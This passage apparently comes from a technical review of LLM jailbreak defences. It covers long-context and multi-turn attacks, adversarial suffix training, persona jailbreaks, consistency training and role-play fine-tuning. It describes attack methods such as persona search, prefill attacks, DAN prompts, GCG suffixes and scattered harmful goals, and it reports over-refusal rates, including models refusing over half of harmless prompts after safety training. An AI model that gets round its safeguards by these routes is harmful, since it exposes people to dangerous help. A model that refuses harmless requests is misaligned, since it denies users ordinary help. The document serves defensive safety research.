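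Even with equal shares, the models refused many more harmless prompts. On XSB, another set of such prompts, the refusal rate of the rule-based ShallowDefend rose from 30.0% to 54.4% with Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% with Qwen. The trained models refuse more than half of these prompts, though the paper calls the loss of helpfulness modest.

XSTest and the over-refusal sets used for X-Boundary consist of single questions, so they don't test whether a model would still tell a nursing student how to recognise an overdose after six turns of discussing overdoses.

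### Replayed and live attackers

ShallowDefend also acknowledges that it tested only "scripted multi-turn attacks replayed statically", and it leaves adaptive attackers as an open problem. The attacker's messages were fixed beforehand in both training and testing. If the model refuses at the third turn, the script continues as though it had answered, whereas a live attacker would notice the refusal and try something else. The human-written attacks have the same weakness, since the people who wrote them were responding to other models.

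X-Teaming attacks the defended model live, composing each message in response to the model's replies and revising messages that set the attack back. Rahman and colleagues report that it succeeded 91.8% of the time against Llama-3-8B, an older model they had trained on SafeMTData, while ActorAttack succeeded only 21.4% of the time. X-Teaming's advantage came partly from using different strategies and partly from adapting, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Running X-Teaming against ShallowDefend would show whether the decision line still works when the attacker can adapt to it.

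## Whether training on short inputs protects long ones

Many-shot and multi-turn attacks add adversarial content to a prompt and also make it longer. Length alone might weaken refusal, because most safety data consists of short exchanges and a model may have seen few refusals late in a long context. To test this, researchers keep the harmful request the same and surround it with text that contains no attack.

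### Adding text without an attack

The benchmark *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs 1,543 harmful instructions with documents averaging 5,424 words. The researchers place each instruction once before its document and once after it, and count the case as safe only if both replies are safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.2% on the instructions alone and 13.4% with the documents. All 16 models did worse with the documents, though Claude 3.5 Haiku fell only from 89.9% to 77.7%.

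Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since the long test requires two safe replies and the short test only one. But if each of Llama's replies were safe 74.2% of the time, independently of the other, both would be safe in 55% of cases, so the scoring alone can't explain a fall to 13.4%.

Besides adding length, the documents can supply material for a harmful answer, since annotators found them by searching for terms such as "money laundering". To isolate this effect, Lu, Cheng and colleagues replaced the documents in 400 cases with random words or unrelated documents of the same length. All four models they tested were least safe with the relevant document. For the Llama 3.1 models, however, safety differed little across the three kinds of text, so even random words apparently caused much of the loss of safety. Relevance mattered more for the GPT-4o models.

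The models split in a similar way when the researchers tested context length. They cut 200 long documents into paragraphs and used the most relevant paragraphs to build contexts of different lengths. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words, then hardly changed as more text was added.

Extra text could hide a harmful request by diluting it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails, separate models that flag harmful inputs and outputs and are trained almost entirely on short text. As inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe inputs that the guardrails caught fell by more than 50% on average. The researchers compared inputs lengthened with harmless filler to inputs lengthened by repeating the unsafe passage, and traced the failure to the shrinking proportion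 of unsafe text, not to length itself. Chat models may not fail to refuse for the same reason, but it would be easy to repeat the comparison with one.

Attacks can succeed less often in longer contexts. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports one set of results in which the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-70B was 91% at about 8,000 tokens and 15% at about 131,000. A model that can no longer use its context well may also be worse at following an attack.

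### Refusal rates in agents

Loss of ability is easier to see in agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four agents tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools such as a search engine. They padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens, which in the main test were random and came after the task.

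GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only halved according to the main text. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at first, then more as the padding neared the model's maximum context length. GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout. No general rule about how length affects refusal would have predicted all four results.

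The type and position of the padding also affected how well the agents performed. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction and worst when it consisted of other task descriptions. The performance of both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, which left the instructions close to where the model had to act.

As GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value, but its score on harmless tasks also fell by half, from 80% to 40%. Much of the reduction in harm therefore came from lost ability. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The model refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, yet its performance continued to decline.

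Grok, by contrast, refused less often as the context grew, but it did not complete more harmful tasks, because by 200,000 tokens it could not complete harmless ones either. A successor that handled long contexts better but refused as rarely would be more dangerous.

Some agents refused only after calling a tool, by which point they might have gathered information or sent a message. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but they became relatively more common with longer padding, especially in Grok. A long-context test of an agent therefore needs to report when the agent refuses, and how it handles harmless tasks of the same length.

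### The square-root theorem

If length can weaken refusal, developers could train models on long inputs, but this takes a lot of compute. Adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the end of a request, make training especially compute-intensive. Developers must run the search themselves, then teach the model to refuse with the suffix attached. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on much shorter suffixes is enough. They say a developer can defend against a suffix of length $M$ by training only on suffixes of length of order $\sqrt{M}$.

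The proof concerns a much simpler model, a transformer with one attention layer and no nonlinear steps, which learns a linear rule from examples. Each prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w^{\top}x_i$, followed by a new input whose label the model must predict. The hidden weights $w$ change from prompt to prompt. The attacker adds $M$ more pairs and can move each of their inputs by a distance of at most $\epsilon$ to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The labels $y_i$ do not change.

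Suppose training uses suffixes of length $M_{\text{train}}$ and the attack uses length $M_{\text{test}}$. If each input has $d$ coordinates, the expected squared error under attack is at most

$$a\,d + \frac{b\,d^2}{N} + c\left(\frac{N M_{\text{test}}}{M_{\text{train}}^2}\right)^2.$$

$a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The theorem assumes that neither suffix is longer than a constant multiple of $N$, that $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and that the inputs have bounded variance. It also assumes that training starts from a particular set of small weights and runs to convergence. Training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss because the exact loss is too hard to analyse.

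Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. If an attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the bound the same, because $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}^2$ both grow by a factor of 4. For example, if training on 10-token suffixes gives adequate protection against 30-token suffixes, training on 20 tokens should give similar protection against 120.

The theorem doesn't establish whether 10 tokens are adequate, because it leaves the constants unspecified. The factor of $N$ in the last term is another limit. If the harmless part of the prompt doubles in length, that term quadruples, and the training suffix has to be about 1.4 times as long to bring it back down. The square-root rule therefore covers longer attacks in a prompt of fixed length, but not the addition of harmless text. Adding such text may not make the model less safe, since the expression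 is only an upper bound.

### Tests on five models

Fu, Ding and colleagues then trained five open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, using five search methods, including GCG, the one they had used in training. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting, including against the longest suffixes. This training took about 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

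With GCG, attack success correlated with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ in all five models (coefficients above 0.7). With two other methods, the correlation was significant in only some models. The remaining two methods nearly always failed against the trained models, which left little variation to explain.

These correlations are stronger evidence for the practical advice than for the square-root rule. Any rule in which longer attacks do more damage and longer training gives more protection would produce a positive correlation. A direct test would compare how well the square root and other powers of $M_{\text{test}}$ predict attack success.

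Suffix training also reduced the success of two attacks that use no suffix. Training with 20-token suffixes completely stopped DeepInception, which sets the request inside layers of fiction, on both models tested. PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, still succeeded 42% of the time against Vicuna, down from 84%, and 25% of the time against Qwen, down from 71%. Training with 50-token suffixes gave no further protection against PAIR, which succeeded 55% of the time against Vicuna and 26% against Qwen.

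There are good reasons not to extend the rule to many-shot prompts. In the theorem, the attacker distorts the example inputs but leaves the labels unchanged, whereas a many-shot jailbreak uses fluent examples with harmful answers. The longest suffix in the experiments was also only 120 tokens, shorter than the average single shot in Ackerman and Panickssery's prompts. When Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to 10 shots, adding shots still increased the attack's effectiveness at the same rate as before training. Conversations differ even more from the theorem's setting, because the attacker can choose each message after reading the model's last reply.

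### Harmful goals that the model has to infer

All of these tests state the harmful request somewhere in the prompt. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared stated goals with goals the model has to infer. In one condition, they placed a complete harmful request inside text from books. In the others, they scattered fragments through the text, none of which contained the whole request. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question asking the model to combine the information. Scattering the goal is not strictly a context shift, since the request no longer appears.

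A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5, full compliance, counted as unsafe. When the request stated its goal, replies averaged over 15 models were safe 100% of the time without any book text and 95% of the time with 64,000 tokens of it. Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 55%, but the other 14 models stayed at 91% or above. For most of these models, unrelated text did little to weaken refusal of an explicit request. The result looks much better than those from the LongSafety benchmark, but the models here are newer, the added text is unrelated to the request, and the scoring is more lenient.

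When the models had to infer the goal, the average fell from 55% without book text to 42% with 64,000 tokens of it. Length again affected models differently. GPT-oss-120b fell from 91% to 40% and GPT-5.2 from 85% to 78%, while Qwen3-Next rose from 44% to 60%.

If a model failed to understand the fragments, its reply would count as safe, so such failures can't explain the unsafe replies. A control experiment confirms that the models could put the pieces together, with GPT-oss-20b reconstructing scattered harmless goals in 95% to 100% of cases. More reasoning before the answer helped the models recognise harm. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's safety on inferred goals rose from 12% with low reasoning effort to 63% with high effort.

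Fu, Shahgir and colleagues also tested two safety-tuned versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. SafePATH aligns the beginning of the model's reasoning, and STAR-1 fine-tunes the model on about 1,000 safety examples. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Safe, goal stated | Safe, goal inferred | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
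| SafePATH | 100.0 | 82.3 | 41.2 |
| STAR-1 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 36.4 |

Tests on stated goals alone would have made the two methods look equally good. Both also improved safety on inferred goals, and SafePATH did so by much more. But both made the model refuse over a third of the harmless questions, so some of the improvement may come from a general tendency to refuse. Testing the tuned models on the scattered harmless goals would help to settle this, but the researchers ran that control on other models.

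### Safety data built from long documents

In a separate project also called *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether long safety data works better than short data. They built a training set of 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Some pair a misleading question with a harmless document, some hide harmful statements in a long text, and others are many-shot jailbreaks. Every example ends in a safe reply.

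To separate the effect of length from that of the questions, the researchers made a second version with the same questions and replies but without the long contexts. They trained Llama and Qwen on each version, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary long-context data, and did the same with two existing sets of short safety data. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the models chose the safe option.

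| Safety data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF (short) | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails (short) | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| New questions without long contexts | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| New questions with long contexts | 54.5 | 63.7 |

Long contexts helped, adding 4.1 points for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen. But the same questions without them produced more than 60% of the total improvement, so the choice of questions mattered more than the length. Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data combined with ordinary long data can't replace long safety data. Their results support a weaker claim, that the combination produces most of the improvement.

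Unexpectedly, training with the long contexts made a bigger difference on short inputs. On adversarial prompts from SALAD-Bench, a short-context safety test, Llama scored 13.8% when trained without the long contexts and 33.7% with them, while Qwen scored 14.7% and 35.7%. Perhaps learning to detect harm in a long document also helps a model detect it in a misleadingly framed prompt, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

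The gains from training also extended to inputs longer than the training examples. Huang and colleagues trained on at most 32,000 tokens, and all six models they tested at 128,000 chose the safe option more often than before training. Qwen2.5-7B kept its full gain of about 15 points. Llama-3.1-8B's gain shrank with length, from 7.4 points at 32,000 tokens to 3.4 at 64,000 and 1.4 at 128,000.

The benchmark also includes five kinds of task that were absent from training, and Llama improved much more on these (12.0 points) than on the familiar ones (0.5 points). This is only limited evidence of transfer, because at least one of the held-out tasks measures safety poorly. In that task, the model reads a crime novel and must say what crime a character committed, how they did it, and how they could escape the law. The scoring treats refusal as the safe answer, although a reader could have good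 reasons to ask about the plot. A model that had only become quicker to refuse would therefore score higher. Average scores on ordinary long-document tasks rose in all six models, but Huang and colleagues did not test harmless questions that sound harmful, which would show whether the models had become too cautious.

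## Persona-diverse safety data and persona-invariant training

A one-sentence persona prompt can make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. One way to train against this is to give the model many different personas and pair each harmful request with a safe answer, so that it learns to refuse whatever persona it is given. This helps only as far as the model generalizes from the personas it has seen. Another way is to add a term to the loss that penalizes the model for changing its reply to a harmful request when it is given a persona. The penalty targets the persona's effect directly, but it relies on the model replying safely when it has no persona.

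Li and colleagues use both in a method they call Persona-Invariant Alignment (PIA). They also trained a version without the penalty, which shows how much each part contributes.

### Training data from 100 personas

To find personas, PIA has a language model repeatedly rewrite and combine character descriptions, and keeps those that most often lead the target model to comply. From the results, Li and colleagues chose 100 varied personas, each of which was under 120 tokens and had produced harmful replies in at least 60% of attempts.

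They used these personas to make 10,000 preference pairs. In each pair, the prompt combines a persona with a harmful request, the rejected reply is the harmful answer the model gave to that prompt, and the preferred reply is safe. Another 10,000 pairs cover harmful requests without a persona. The remaining 15,000 examples are for ordinary fine-tuning, and consist of 60% general instructions and 40% harmless questions that sound harmful.

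If personas appeared only alongside harmful requests in this mixture, the model could learn to treat any persona as a sign of danger. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite the answers in a third of the ordinary examples in the voice of a random persona.

### A penalty on the persona's effect

The penalty comes from Li and colleagues' structural separation hypothesis, the goal that a persona should not change the probability of a safe reply. They express the persona's influence as the mutual information $I(Y;P\mid q)$ between the reply $Y$ and the persona $P$ for a fixed request $q$, which is zero when the persona makes no difference to the reply.

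Computing this exactly would require averaging the model's replies over every possible persona. But for any distribution of replies $\rho$ that ignores the persona,

$$I(Y;P\mid q) \le \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid p,q)\,\big\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid q)\big)\Big].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. Li and colleagues use the model's own replies without a persona as $\rho$, since chat models usually refuse direct requests. They then swap the order of the two distributions to get the penalty

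$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIC}} = \mathbb{E}_{p,q}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)]\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid p,q)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the reply without a persona as a fixed target. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making its persona-free replies as harmful as its replies in character.

Suppose a reply can only be a refusal or an answer, and the model refuses a request with probability 0.98 without a persona but 0.20 with one. The penalty is

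$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.20} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.80} \approx 1.56 - 0.07 \approx 1.48 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms. If the model refuses with probability 0.90 under the persona, the penalty is only

$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.90} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.10} \approx 0.05 \text{ nats}.$$

Training therefore concentrates on the personas that change the decision most.

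With the distributions in the order used in the bound, the penalty in this example could never exceed $\ln(1/0.02)$, about 3.9 nats. In the order Li and colleagues chose, called forward KL, it grows without limit as the chance of a refusal under the persona approaches zero. They say they chose it because the other order tends to make a model settle on one stock reply, whereas forward KL makes it cover the full range of its plain refusals. The bound no longer applies to the quantity they minimise, although both versions reach zero exactly when the persona has no effect.

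The penalty is also stricter than the goal requires, because it compares the probabilities of the words and not just whether the replies are safe. It therefore discourages a refusal in pirate slang, even though that is as safe as a plain refusal. The penalty applies only to harmful requests, so it should leave ordinary role-play mostly unaffected. Even when the request is harmful, some of the character can survive. In a published example, a trained model playing a gruff trickster refused to explain how to make a bomb and suggested building a model rocket instead.

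The full loss adds the penalty to the losses for the two kinds of data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIC}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$. The penalty alone would not be enough, because it rewards consistency without any preference for safe replies over harmful ones. The DPO term supplies that preference, and the fine-tuning term is there to preserve general abilities and limit over-refusal.

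### How much the penalty adds

Li and colleagues tested the trained models with unfamiliar personas on seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) on those sets and the average refusal rate on five sets of harmless questions, both in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | Harmless refused | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 5.4 | 30.2 | 12.8 |
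| DPO | 44.7 | 6.7 | 15.2 | 16.2 |
| SFT | 12.2 | 19.7 | 7.5 | 15.8 |
| PIA without the penalty | 9.9 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 18.5 |
| PIA | 5.4 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 17.9 |

The data and the other two losses account for about 92% of the total reduction in both models. The penalty still removes 45% of the remaining successes on Qwen and 28% on Llama, and it slightly reduces over-refusal. But the paper's claim that the penalty is essential for robustness to unfamiliar personas is too strong, since a developer who had only the persona-diverse data would get most of the protection.

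The hardest set was DAN, a collection of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had written and shared. Against the trained Qwen, these prompts still succeeded 17.6% of the time with a persona and 14.0% without one, so most of the remaining failures come from the jailbreak prompts themselves. The penalty cannot correct such failures, because it only pulls the model's reply with a persona towards the reply it gives without one. Against the trained Llama, the prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time with a persona and 3.2% without one, so the persona still makes an attack about four times as likely to succeed.

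The gains transferred somewhat beyond personas. On WildJailbreak's misleadingly framed prompts, attack success fell from 45.8% to 24.2% for Qwen and from 12.5% to 2.4% for Llama. Again, most of the improvement occurred without the penalty.

### Where the test personas came from

The training personas started as descriptions of established characters. The test personas started as descriptions of personality types, and a different search method developed them against Qwen3-Max, a larger model. They are a reasonable test of unfamiliar characters, but not an adaptive attack, because the search did not target the defended models.

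An adaptive attack would probably have been stronger. Before the defence, Li and colleagues attacked Qwen and Llama with personas developed against those models. Averaged over the same seven sets, these personas succeeded about 75% of the time against Qwen and 61% against Llama, compared with 60% and 30% for the test personas. The low final rate for Llama therefore partly reflects a weaker attack.

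The method is designed to repeat the search against the latest model in every round, but the reported settings suggest only one round was run. The 100 personas come from a single completed search, and 546 updates of 64 examples amount to one pass through the 35,000 training examples. Each search took about five hours on four consumer graphics cards, so repeating it on the trained models would have taken little compute.

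### What persona training cost

Over-refusal rose by 3.7 percentage points for Qwen and 5.1 for Llama. Role-playing ability hardly changed. On CharacterEval, which scores how well a model stays in character and holds a conversation, none of the three category averages changed by more than 0.06 on scores of around 3. General abilities also held up, except that Qwen's accuracy on grade-school science questions dropped from 66.9% to 59.3%. DPO and SFT alone caused nearly the same drop, so the penalty was not the cause.

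These tests apparently use no persona for the harmless but harmful-sounding questions, so they miss needless refusals that a persona causes. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with an assigned persona start out more willing to follow harmful requests and more likely to refuse harmless ones. As the conversation continues, their refusals of unsafe requests become more like those of a model without a persona, but needless refusals increase in conversations focused on the persona. A model that is safe in character should also answer harmless questions in character. PIA's penalty does not cover these questions, and only the rewritten third of the ordinary examples directly trains the model to answer them in character.

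### The same answer with and without a wrapper

Irpan and colleagues apply invariance to a wider range of changes. Their consistency training pairs a plain request with the same request inside a misleading wrapper, such as a role-play scenario, added text, or a long list of harmless requests. It aims to make the model treat the wrapped prompt as it would the plain one.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which earlier researchers developed to reduce biased reasoning, works on the model's output. The model answers the plain prompt, and that answer becomes the target for the wrapped prompt, with the usual fine-tuning loss. Because the targets come from the model itself, a developer who changes the refusal policy does not need to rewrite a separate set of refusals.

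Activation consistency training (ACT), described earlier, instead matches the two prompts' activations over their shared final tokens and does not train on replies.

The training requests came from HarmBench. Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where a model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table shows results in percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. ClearHarm and WildGuardTest contain harmful requests. The last two columns give the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

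| Training | ClearHarm: ASR | WildGuardTest: ASR | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT, but it made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The training included no harmless examples to counter this. Some BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less. The two sets of harmless questions are small, with 86 and 105 questions, so the differences between methods on XSTest could be due to chance.

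The gap between BCT and ACT depends on the model. In Gemma 2 27B, ACT reduced attack success on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5%, and BCT reduced it to 3.5%. In the newer Gemma 3 27B, ACT reduced it only from 76.4% to 56.3%, while BCT reduced it to 11.0%.

BCT and PIA's penalty are similar. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a version of BCT that matches the model's probabilities for each token on the plain prompt, instead of training on one written answer. At the temperature used in the paper, this version's loss differs from a forward KL penalty only by a constant, so the two have the same gradient. The main difference is that PIA changes the persona, while BCT changes the wrapper.

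### Why training on outputs stopped more jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches the model to be cautious about judging a request harmful, so that it rarely flags harmless requests but misses many harmful ones. This describes the results well but does not explain why they occur.

A more likely cause is that ACT controls little of the process. It constrains activations only in the ending that the two prompts share, which may be just a marker that closes the prompt if the wrapper adds text after the request. Irpan and colleagues tried matching activations at every position, but training became unstable. Once the model starts its reply, each new token can attend to the whole prompt again, including the wrapper. BCT also affects these steps because it trains the reply itself.

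An experiment on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer, illustrates the problem. The researchers replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations for the whole prompt, at every layer, with those from a prompt without the user's opinion. This raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%, whereas replacing activations at only one layer raised it to 65%. The researchers suggest that attention to the user's opinion during the reply may explain some of the failures that remained after replacement at every layer.

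The two methods also seem to work differently inside the model. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, BCT increased the distance between the activations for plain and wrapped prompts, even though the answers became more consistent. In the terms used earlier for refusal, BCT moves the boundary and leaves the displacement in place, while ACT shrinks the displacement. If the same holds for jailbreaks, it would explain why BCT caused more over-refusal, the known risk of moving the boundary. But the researchers did not measure these distances in their jailbreak experiments.

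ACT may also produce a different kind of safe reply from BCT. Gemini more often stayed in character and dodged the question when trained with ACT, whereas it tended to refuse directly when trained with BCT. The in-character dodges resemble the harmless redirections that Lu and colleagues saw when they steered models along the Assistant Axis.

It is less clear how well consistency training works on wrappers it was not trained on. Irpan and colleagues tested on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks without separating them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains on 100 HarmBench requests with jailbroken versions and tests on 100 others in the same format, which checks for transfer to new requests but not to new kinds of wrapper. Gautam and colleagues compared four consistency methods on five models but did not test ACT on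 jailbreaks, so their study cannot confirm the gap between ACT and BCT.

### Safety lost in role-play fine-tuning

Companies that offer chatbots with a fixed character often fine-tune the model on that character's lines. This changes the model's weights rather than its context, but the effects show how closely a character and its safety behaviour can be linked. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B on each of 95 characters. The fine-tuned models refused an average of 74.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests, down from 98.5% before fine-tuning.

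The drop in refusals depended heavily on the character. After fine-tuning, the model playing Queen Catherine refused 94.0% of harmful requests and the one playing Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, and the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger refused only 23.5%.

Zhao and colleagues try to prevent this with Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT), which identifies the training replies that do the most damage. For each character, they run the original model with two system prompts, one that describes the character and one that adds unsafe instructions to that description. A training reply counts as risky if the model assigns it a higher probability under the second prompt. By this test, 41% of Gaston's replies are risky, compared with 20% of Hawking's.

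The model still trains on all the lines, but a KL penalty on the risky ones keeps its output close to that of the model before fine-tuning. PIA's penalty instead compares the same model's replies with and without a persona.

The table gives averages over ten characters for Llama-3-8B. The role-play score measures word overlap with reference answers, and the other columns give the percentage of requests refused.

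| Training | Role-play score | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 95.1 | 78.8 |
| Role-play fine-tuning | 26.6 | 73.0 | 46.1 |
| With penalty on random lines | 25.6 | 82.9 | 46.4 |
| SaRFT (penalty on risky lines) | 26.9 | 87.1 | 62.5 |

For direct requests, applying the penalty to randomly chosen lines achieves about 70% of SaRFT's improvement, and applying it only to lines the test had marked as safe does almost as well. Selection matters much more for jailbreaks, where the random penalty has almost no effect. Even with SaRFT, Llama remains well below its original safety, while Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B lose only two to three points on direct requests and resist jailbreaks better than before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues think they resist jailbreaks better partly because role-play training makes them worse at decoding encrypted or code-based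 requests, which would be a loss of ability rather than a gain in safety.

### Training in a safe character

If adopting a villainous persona weakens a model's refusals, adopting a conscientious one might strengthen them. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Supervised Safe-Role Fine-Tuning (SSRFT), which trains one safe character into the model instead of preparing it to resist many unsafe ones. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses a related method, adversarial training on personality statements.

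Pang and colleagues had a language model invent a fictional person who is honest, kind and competent at almost any task. The model then answered 609 questions from personality and values surveys as that person. It also turned survey items into everyday situations, so that a question about making friends easily became one about a gathering at a new neighbour's house. The researchers added refusals of 240 harmful requests, in which the character explains the moral reasons for refusing. The training prompts don't include the description of the character, so the model being trained has to learn the character from the answers.

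The comparison model was fine-tuned on ordinary chat data and plain refusals of the same 240 requests, with almost the same total number of tokens. Each cell below gives the result in percent for this plain fine-tuning, then for SSRFT. The prefill attacks supply a compliant opening for the reply.

| Model | ASR, five test sets | ASR with prefill | Harmless XSTest questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
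| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1 → 14.4 | 41.3 → 19.6 | 24.0 → 35.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.7 → 1.8 | 65.1 → 23.3 | 24.4 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.3 → 8.7 | 42.6 → 16.5 | 30.0 → 54.0 |
| LRC-4B | 22.2 → 18.8 | 12.7 → 5.0 | 49.6 → 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20.6 → 21.9 | 17.2 → 28.6 | 26.4 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.9 → 3.5 | 6.7 → 1.9 | 56.8 → 66.4 |

SSRFT worked best on the first four models, where it more than halved the success of prefill attacks. None of these models had chat training of its own, though LRC-4B had learned from a chat model. On the two chat models, SSRFT was less effective than plain refusals against ordinary attacks, and it made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more vulnerable to prefill attacks than it was with no extra training. Developers therefore have little reason to expect SSRFT to help protect an existing chat model.

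The results are also mixed for DAN-style prompts, the attacks most relevant here, which tell the model to play an unrestricted character. After SSRFT, they succeeded against Llama 13.7% of the time, compared with 30.1% after plain fine-tuning, but they still succeeded against LRC-4B 48.4% of the time. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SSRFT left the success rate unchanged at 7.2%, while training on plain refusals lowered it to 1.3%.

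The safe character probably does not explain the gains. Pang and colleagues measured how settled each model's personality was by the spread of its answers to a different questionnaire. Gemma-2-2B became much safer, but the spread barely changed. Qwen2.5-3B's answers varied far less, but SSRFT gave no advantage over plain refusals against ordinary attacks. The gains may come from the refusals, which give reasons and so rely less on a stock opening that a prefill can replace. Keeping these refusals but swapping the personality data for ordinary chat would test this.

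Another comparison supports this. Without the everyday situations, all six models resisted ordinary attacks better, and LRC-4B's attack success rate was only 2.6%, but the models answered far fewer harmless questions. Adding more of the character's everyday answers made the models more helpful and less safe, much as adding ordinary harmless data does in other methods.

Training the character into the weights worked better than describing it in a prompt. With the description in the system prompt, attack success against LRC-4B fell from 37.2% to 33.0%, compared with 18.8% after SSRFT.

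### When invariance is the wrong target

A persona can also make a model safer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for attacks in JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%. A penalty like PIA's would penalize this improvement. If the two rates are treated as probabilities for a single request, the penalty is about 0.07 nats, and training would reduce it by making the model refuse less often under the Safety Monitor persona. PIA avoids this in practice because all its training personas are harmful.

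A one-sided penalty would solve the problem in principle:

$$\max\big(0,\ \pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid q) - \pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid p,q)\big).$$

A penalty equal to the drop in the probability of a safe reply is zero for the Safety Monitor and 0.78 for the persona that lowers refusal from 0.98 to 0.20. It ignores the wording of a refusal, so a pirate persona could still refuse in slang. However, estimating the probability of a safe reply requires many sampled replies and a judge, whereas the KL penalty uses probabilities that the model already computes.

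Some contexts change whether a request is harmful. A model might reasonably be cautious when a stranger asks what dose of a sedative would stop a dog's breathing, but a veterinary clinic that has set up its own assistant needs a direct answer. A question about mixing strong cocktails is ordinary on a cookery site but out of place in an app for children. A model trained to ignore this context would be too strict in the clinic and too lax in the children's app.

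Li and colleagues' goal excludes such cases in principle, because it applies only when the intent is harmful. But training data contain requests without the intent behind them, so the developer has to decide which requests are harmful in every context. It also helps to distinguish a character the model plays from information about who is asking. An instruction to speak as a trickster is no evidence that a request for a bomb is safer. Some traits, such as cheerfulness, are equally irrelevant, and there is little reason to let them affect refusals. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) finds that traits can change a model's refusal decisions and proposes tuning to reduce the effect.

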